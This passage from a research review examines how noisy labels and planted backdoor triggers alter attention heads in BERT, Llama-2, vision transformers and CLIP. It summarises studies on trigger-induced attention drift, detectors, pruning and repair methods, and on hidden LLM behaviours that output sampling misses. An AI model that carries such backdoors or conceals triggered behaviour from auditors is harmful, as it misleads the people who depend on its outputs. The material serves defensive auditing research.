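Low-rank updates are a weaker explanation. Qwen2 and Llama-2 were fine-tuned with a form of LoRA, a method that leaves a pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that this limits memorisation. If the original matrix has $d$ rows and $k$ columns and the thin matrices have an inner dimension, or rank, of $r$, the update has

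$$r(d + k - r)$$

degrees of freedom. Steele proves that it cannot fit every possible set of labels once the number of examples exceeds this figure, and that, in a simplified model of training, clean patterns come first and noise later. Lower ranks lengthen the clean phase.

For the sentiment task, Llama-2 was fine-tuned with rank-32 updates. The update to a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then has about 261,000 degrees of freedom, far more than the 10,000 training examples. The model had many such matrices, so Steele's limit would not have prevented it from memorising the labels. More importantly, GPT-2's attention also changed little, even though its fine-tuning updated all the weights without LoRA. When the same study used LoRA on GPT-2, accuracy at a flip rate of 40% was 73.9%, compared with 75.5% for full fine-tuning, so LoRA showed no sign of extra protection.

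It is also uncertain whether bad data needs more directions than a low-rank update provides. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) found that low-quality instruction data produced larger gradients than high-quality data, but spread over fewer directions. This finding may not apply to randomly wrong labels, which the model may have to learn as many separate exceptions.

The remaining explanation is that other parts of the model learn the errors. Du and colleagues traced memorised wrong sums to feed-forward neurons, and Sakamoto and Sato's full transformer layer fitted wrong labels that attention alone had not. In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported a compatible result in a much larger model, with an eight-billion-parameter language component. They trained it to answer questions about images, using 100,000 examples, 60% of which had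 incorrect responses. Its average score was 39.1, compared with 61.7 after clean training. Disabling the 1.4% of weights that strongly influenced the loss on corrupted examples but not on clean ones raised the score to 57.1.

So the model had kept most of its ability to give correct answers. Another experiment by Gou and colleagues supports this. When they corrupted the responses for only some kinds of task, the model performed nearly as well on the uncorrupted kinds as it did after clean training. However, they selected weights from linear layers that include the query and key matrices as well as the feed-forward layers. Their result therefore suggests that the damage is reversible, but doesn't show whether it lies outside attention.

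The disagreement is probably smaller than it appears, because the choice of inputs and the averaging are enough to hide the kind of change the proofs predict. Other layers could also plausibly absorb the effects of the corruption, particularly when labels are flipped at random, but nobody has tested this directly in the language models where attention seemed stable.

### A measurement that would decide

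A decisive experiment would fine-tune the same pretrained model on clean data and on data with randomly flipped labels, continuing until the second model reproduced the wrong labels. It would then measure each head's attention at the position that produces the answer, excluding the attention sink, and compare the two models on mislabelled training examples, clean training examples and new inputs. A second clean run with a different seed would provide the missing baseline for how much attention varies between runs without corrupted labels.

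If the proofs apply to large models, some heads should attend to different tokens in the mislabelled examples. If overfitting is also benign, the same heads should attend to the usual tokens in new inputs. A change that appeared in a few heads but not in the layer average would confirm the averaging explanation. Repeating the experiment with and without LoRA, and from pretrained and random starting weights, would test the other two explanations.

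One could test whether the wrong label depends on attention by substituting the clean model's attention weights into the noisy model as it processes a mislabelled example, leaving the noisy model's value vectors and feed-forward layers unchanged. If the model then gave the true label, the wrong one would depend on the noisy model's own attention weights. If it still gave the wrong label, other parts of the model would be enough to produce it.

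Even then, a head in a late layer may attend to different tokens only because earlier layers have changed its input vectors. Exchanging the head's query and key matrices, instead of its attention weights, would show whether the head itself had learned a new selection rule.

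## Inspecting trained models for heads that read the wrong thing

Comparing a noisy model with a clean twin requires training both. An auditor usually has only one finished model, often trained by somebody else, and wants to know whether any of its attention heads read tokens they should ignore. The usual procedure is to look for a head that gives such a token high attention weight, and then to intervene.

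Changing the input, for example by removing a word from a review or a mark from an image, shows whether a token attracts the head's attention. Changing the head, for example by ablation, shows whether the model's output depends on what the head reads. Researchers have good evidence on both questions for planted triggers, but only on the first for the best-known recent case in medical images.

### How a planted trigger moves attention

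Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, fine-tuned 1,375 BERT models to classify reviews, training about half of the models on data with a planted trigger. Both kinds of model were almost equally accurate on ordinary reviews. On IMDB film reviews, the trigger-trained models scored 90.3% and the others 91.0%. When the trigger was present, the trigger-trained models misclassified about 97% of the IMDB reviews.

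Lyu and colleagues studied attention heads in which a large share of the tokens give their highest weight to the same token. They sorted these "focus heads" by the kind of token they focused on in ordinary reviews. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words such as "brilliant", separator heads focus on punctuation or the special markers at the start and end of the text, and the rest focus on other words. When the trigger was inserted, many heads shifted their focus to it, whatever the rest of the review was about.

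The table shows the results for the film reviews. Pruning means removing all drifting heads of one type.

| Type of head | Trigger-trained models with drift | Clean models with drift | Focus heads per trigger-trained model | Drifting heads per trigger-trained model | Accuracy gain on triggered reviews after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 79% | 10% | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.2 points |
| Separator | 86% | 1% | 47.3 | 13.9 | 22.3 points |
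| Other words | 81% | 18% | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 points |

Most drifting heads were in the last three layers, and the other three review datasets gave similar results.

The separator heads mattered most, which is surprising because a sentiment classifier would be expected to depend on the heads that read sentiment words. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this is because there are more separator heads. That explains only part of the result, because pruning also gained more per head, about 1.6 points for each drifting separator head compared with 0.4 for each semantic head and 0.9 for each head of the third type. Another possible reason is that separators often serve as attention sinks. A head that attends to a sink adds little to the output, so it can start to contribute when the trigger appears without losing another function.

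Pruning all three types together raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 to 32 points, depending on the dataset. On the film reviews, accuracy rose from about 3% to 34%, so about two thirds of the triggered reviews still got the wrong label. Some of the improvement may come from general damage to the model, since a classifier reduced to guessing would score 50%. Pruning removed up to 26 heads per model, along with the connections that carry information past them. Lyu and colleagues did not prune an equal number of other heads for comparison.

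They also built a detector that doesn't need to know the trigger. It inserts 5,486 neutral words into clean sentences one at a time, keeps those that reverse most of the predictions, and checks whether any of them makes attention drift. It classified 94% to 97% of the models correctly. However, the triggers were also neutral words, apparently from the same list, which makes the search easier than it would be in a real audit.

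### Blanking and repairing attention

Each column of a head's attention matrix contains the weights that one token receives. Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AtPatch*, used these columns for a more direct test. They took a vision transformer trained on handwritten digits with a planted trigger and, on 100 images where the trigger worked, set the column of one token at a time to zero. The trigger still worked on only 3 images when its own columns were zeroed, compared with an average of 99.3 when any other column was zeroed.

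This is strong evidence that the trigger acts through attention, but weaker evidence that it acts through unusually high attention. The weights in the trigger's columns were very high, averaging 0.71. But blanking a column stops every other token from attending to the trigger, which is almost the same as removing the trigger from the image, so blanking could have just as large an effect even if the weights were modest.

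Weng and colleagues' repair method better tests whether the amount of attention matters. A detector flags suspicious columns while the model runs. The method replaces their weights with the average from clean inputs and scales up the other columns until each row sums to one again. If a token gives the trigger a weight of 0.71 and the clean average at that position is 0.02, the method lowers the trigger's weight to 0.02 and multiplies the others by $0.98/0.29 \approx 3.4$. The model can still read the trigger, but only as much as it would read an ordinary token.

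Over nine combinations of dataset and trigger type, this reduced the trigger's average success rate from 98.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.1 points. Two variants of the method help to explain the result:

- Replacing randomly chosen columns left the success rate at 89% in one of the harder cases, compared with 0.9% for the full method.
- Replacing the right columns without scaling up the others left it at 22% in another case, compared with 0.6%. In the example above, the trigger would have a weight of 0.02 while all the other tokens together had only 0.29, so its relative share would still be more than three times too high.

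The trigger's attention relative to the other tokens therefore seems to matter, but skipping the rescaling also shrinks the layer's total output, which could have its own effects.

Weng and colleagues generate the detector's training examples with an existing method that searches for the smallest change to an image that pushes the model towards one class. The repair therefore works only if this search finds something close to the real trigger. In six difficult cases, the detector wrongly flagged 2% to 10% of clean attention maps. These errors seem to do little harm, since accuracy changed little.

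The detector averages attention weights over all heads in a layer. A planted trigger remains visible in this average because many tokens and heads attend to it at once. Randomly flipped labels provide no single token for them all to attend to, so averaging could have hidden a change in a few heads in the fine-tuning experiments with wrong labels.

Weng and colleagues also applied the method to models with no planted trigger that make predictions about people from tables of personal data. Changing only a protected attribute such as age, race or gender changed the prediction for 9.9% of people on average before the repair and 0.04% after it. So attention to an ordinary misleading feature can affect predictions much as attention to a trigger does. The repaired models may still be unfair, because other columns can contain much of the same information.

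### Triggers without a single token

A trigger can also be a sentence structure or a writing style. No single token then attracts all the attention, so methods that look for drift work less well. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method that prunes drifting heads in BERT. On sentiment classification, it reduced the attack success rate to 17% for a word trigger but only to 35% for a structural trigger.

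Jin and colleagues instead look for heads that become unusually alike. They compared the attention patterns of pairs of heads in three versions of Llama-2, each with a different kind of trigger, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. The cutoff for the most similar 1% of pairs ranged across the versions from 0.89 to 0.93 on ordinary inputs and from 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones. Their explanation is that the trigger alone determines the answer, so many heads attend to it and few attend to anything else.

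Similarity is an ambiguous sign, though. If two heads each give 0.9 of their attention to the same attention sink and the remaining 0.1 to two different words, their patterns still have a cosine similarity of 0.988. Jin and colleagues therefore combine similarity with a measure of how strongly each head influences the loss. They train the suspicious heads to match the average attention of the safe ones, then fine-tune the model on a few clean examples, changing the suspicious heads least.

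Across all their tests, this reduced the triggers' success rates from between 76% and 100% to between 9% and 30%. Most of the reduction came from the change in attention. For the word trigger in BERT, that change reduced the success rate to 18% without fine-tuning, while fine-tuning alone left it at 53%. But the change in attention also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by nine points, evidently because the suspicious heads had been helping to classify those reviews too. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy.

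*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found the same overlap in eight-billion-parameter language models with triggers that switch the output language. The heads that respond to the trigger are mostly those that encode the output language in ordinary use. An auditor who looks for a separate set of bad heads may therefore not find one.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) provides the clearest evidence about how a single head selects tokens. Its experiments replaced one head's attention with equal weights on all tokens, so the head still passed on information but no longer favoured some tokens over others. In the layers that mattered most, this reduced the trigger's success by 38% to 60%.

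Attention is only part of the mechanism. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) identified the feed-forward layers as the most important component. The two findings are compatible if attention carries the trigger to the position where the model produces its answer and a feed-forward layer turns it into the wrong output, much as in the addition model with memorised sums. This could also partly explain why pruning heads in BERT left most of the triggered behaviour in place.

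### A head that attends to the corner of chest X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched for a similar problem in a model that nobody had attacked. Hospitals often print patient or equipment details in the corner of an X-ray, and a model could use these as a shortcut.

ViT-Base divides an image into 196 patches and has 144 attention heads. On one X-ray with lettering in the top-left corner, head L8H10 in layer 8 gave a single corner patch an attention weight of 0.346. Attention spread equally across the patches would have given it 0.005, and no other head gave any patch more than 0.124.

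Muhumuza and Kalenzi then took 200 X-rays and compared the average weight of the nine patches in the top-left corner with that of 36 patches in the centre, which represent the lungs. In 123 images (62%), the corner patches got more than twice as much attention per patch. Their average weight in those images was 0.0164, so together they received about 15% of the head's attention, roughly three times an equal share. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report that the head puts 34.6% of its attention on the lettering in these images, but that figure comes from the single X-ray they examined earlier.

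The affected images had an average corner-to-lung ratio of 57.5, compared with 0.77 for the others (p < 0.0001). Because this ratio defines the two groups, the difference is not additional evidence that the head reads text.

Removing the lettering gives better evidence. Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with plain grey, but the head attended to the grey patch even more. They then used inpainting, which fills an area with texture from its surroundings, and attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold in the affected images and stayed about the same in the others.

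So the head attends to something in the corner, but it may not be the text. The affected images had more contrast there but not significantly more edges, which lettering would be expected to add. Inpainting removes the contrast along with the letters, and the head also attended to the grey patch, which had no letters. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call L8H10 both an "annotation-reader" and a "corner-contrast detector", and the second seems a better description. Replacing the text with a meaningless pattern of the same contrast would test this.

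The shift towards the lungs is also smaller than it sounds. If the corner lost its entire 15% of the attention and the other patches shared it in proportion, each patch's weight would rise by a factor of about 1.18 anyway. The lung patches also started low, with an average weight of 0.0026 before the grey-patch test. The 1.52-fold increase brings that to 0.0040, which is still below an equal share.

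### What X-ray training did to the head

The model that contained L8H10 had learned from ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, so the head did not come from X-ray training, wrong labels or hospital lettering. Similar heads seem to be common in such models. L8H10 favoured the corner in 79% of 200 X-rays from a second collection, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi found comparable heads in DeiT-Base and ViT-Large. However, they searched each model for its most suspicious head, and finding one that favours a corner is less surprising when there are hundreds to search.

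A head that already finds lettering could still become harmful. If the lettering in a hospital's data predicts the diagnosis, fine-tuning only has to connect the head's output to the answer, which should be easier than learning to find the lettering from scratch.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned the model on 200 X-rays to see whether the head would change. When they updated only the last two of the twelve layers, 122 of the 123 affected images stayed affected. This was not a real test, because updating those two layers could not change the head in layer 8 or anything it reads. The attention weights should have stayed exactly the same, so the change in even one image suggests that something else differed between the measurements.

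Updating all layers for 15 epochs was a fairer test, and 121 of the 123 images (98.4%) stayed affected. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may even entrench the behaviour because the lettering helps to predict the disease, but they did not show that the lettering predicts the labels in these data. The total number of affected images rose only from 123 to 125, while the average corner-to-lung ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

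A simpler explanation is that if the diagnosis hardly depends on L8H10, the attention gradient is small and fine-tuning will barely change what the head reads. Fine-tuning on 200 images with a low learning rate may not be enough to change much in any case.

### Why ablation found no specific effect

Muhumuza and Kalenzi next ablated L8H10 in two X-ray classifiers that others had fine-tuned. If the head makes the classifier rely on the corner, ablation should change more diagnoses in the affected images than in the rest.

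| Ablation | Changed diagnoses, affected images | Changed diagnoses, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10, first classifier | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10, second classifier | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| L8H10 and two more heads, first classifier | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many heads carry the same information about the corner, so the others make up for the missing ones. Transformers do often have such redundancy, and the results fit this explanation. But they fit equally well with a head that has no particular influence on the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi reject this second explanation because, they argue, two interventions have causally verified the signal. Those interventions changed the image and measured the head's attention, so they show that the corner affects the head, but not whether the head affects the diagnosis.

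The three-head ablation tests for redundancy only if the two additional heads attend to the corner, which the study does not show. Those two heads were chosen because they concentrate their attention on few patches. They mostly read nearby patches and give no patch a weight above about 0.09.

There were also no control heads, so it is unclear whether changing 5% of diagnoses is a lot. Ablating a single head usually has little effect. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated individual heads in a vision transformer trained to match images with Chinese captions. Of 30 heads in the first three layers, 29 left the average retrieval score between 79.8 and 80.2, and one lowered it to 78.8. L8H10 is in a later layer of a different model, but one would still expect a null result for a single head by default.

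A non-significant p-value doesn't rule out an effect either. The first comparison rests on about six changed diagnoses among the affected images and four among the others. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +6 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate specific effect.

Comparing the classifiers' diagnoses of the same X-rays before and after inpainting would be more informative. Inpainting removes the lettering for every head at once, so no other head could still pick it up. If the diagnoses changed more in the affected images than in the others, that would indicate that the classifier depends on something in the corner. If they stayed the same, L8H10 would probably be harmless on these images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had both the inpainted images and the classifiers, but they report only the change in attention.

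### Text-reading heads that do matter

Work on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, provides stronger evidence. When a picture of one object has the name of another written on it, CLIP often identifies the named object instead of the pictured one. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked CLIP's heads by how much attention they give to the area with the text, then ablated them in that order, keeping only the ablations that helped. Removing at most a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on images with misleading text by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on a standard test by less than one point.

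Hufe and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly. In these heads, the token that collects information for the final answer can attend either to the image or to itself, and attending to itself works as an attention sink. When they forced more attention onto the sink, the misleading text influenced the output less, and when they forced less onto it, the text influenced the output more. This is evidence that attention in these heads affects the output, and such evidence is missing for L8H10. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) has since located such heads without labelled examples, and reports improvements of up to 46.9% from suppressing them.

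CLIP's text-reading heads formed unintentionally during training, presumably because words in an image often match its caption and are therefore useful to read. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) describes another example, in film reviews where an actor's name served as a shortcut to the label. Certain heads focused on the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching those heads off reduced the model's reliance on the name.

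Where the misleading feature came from therefore matters less than whether training rewarded the model for using it. Training rewarded the use of the planted triggers and the actors' names, and probably of the text in CLIP's images. It is still unknown whether training rewarded the use of the lettering on X-rays.

### What attention maps and outputs can miss

Attention maps can lead an auditor to miss a corrupted head or to suspect a harmless one. In trigger-trained models, the heads that drift attend to normal tokens when the trigger is absent, so maps from ordinary inputs do not expose them. L8H10 looks alarming on ordinary X-rays but may have no influence on the diagnosis. Other internal measures can also mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) estimated how much internal features of a language model contribute to its triggered behaviour, and warns that a late-layer feature can rank highly because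 it helps produce the output, even when changing it does not control the behaviour.

Auditing only a model's outputs can miss a trigger, because a trigger-trained model is about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary inputs. Random sampling helps little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 outputs from a language model with a hidden behaviour related to Harry Potter. Only one output was related to it, and that text would not have activated the behaviour.

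An auditor can learn more from a model's outputs by supplying the right inputs. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes a detector that does not use attention. It inserts many candidate words into the input and records the model's confidence in the correct label, rather than only its final answer. The lowest confidence values clearly separate models trained with a trigger from clean ones.

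Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude from the X-ray results that mechanistic auditing finds problems that behavioural testing cannot. Their experiments do not support this, because they never tested the classifiers on X-rays without lettering. The earlier studies they cite used behavioural tests to find that COVID-19 and pneumonia classifiers relied on hospital artefacts. Measuring accuracy on more data from the same hospital would probably miss such a shortcut, which is a reason to choose different test data. Inspecting heads can help researchers decide what to test. Here, L8H10's attention to the corner suggests testing whether the classifier relies on that region.

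### Removing tokens from the input

A method from Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, starts from the output and does not look at heads. It removes one patch at a time and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the confidence for the full image and $\hat y_{-k}$ is the confidence without patch $k$. A transformer can process an image with a missing patch, so the method needs no filler and avoids the problem that the grey patch caused on the X-rays.

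Kang and colleagues then use hand-drawn boxes around the objects to compare the patches outside each object with those inside it. One index divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside, and the other divides the average outside by the average inside. Suppose removing the most important patch of a dog lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, and removing a background patch with a watermark lowers it by 0.25. The first index is then 2.5, which suggests that the model relies on the watermark. But if the average influence is 0.01 inside the box and 0.002 outside, the second index is only 0.2, because one watermark patch hardly affects an average over a large background.

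On ImageNet, the first index picked out images with watermarks. Its value also depended on how the model was trained. For correctly classified images, it averaged 0.64 in a vision transformer trained with labels, and 0.35 and 0.68 in two models with the same architecture that were pretrained on unlabelled images. In a case study on mammograms, some predictions depended on areas outside the breast, such as fat tissue in the chest.

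A high index is a reason to inspect an image more closely, not proof of a harmful shortcut. Hockey pucks and ping-pong balls had average values above 3 in all three models, largely because they are so small that the models rely on the players and the surroundings. This may be sensible if the ball occupies a single patch. The index is also a ratio, so it can be large even when both influences are tiny. In the model trained with labels, masking the most influential patch lowered confidence by only 0.06 on average. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their indices against known shortcuts.

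Removing patches one at a time can also miss a shortcut that covers several of them. If either half of a watermark is enough for the model to recognise it, removing one half doesn't change the output, so both halves get an influence of zero. Lettering on an X-ray often extends over several patches, so a test of the corner should remove all nine corner patches together and compare the result with removing nine patches elsewhere along the edge. If only removing the corner changes the output, ablating L8H10 and other heads that attend to the corner could show which of them carry the information.
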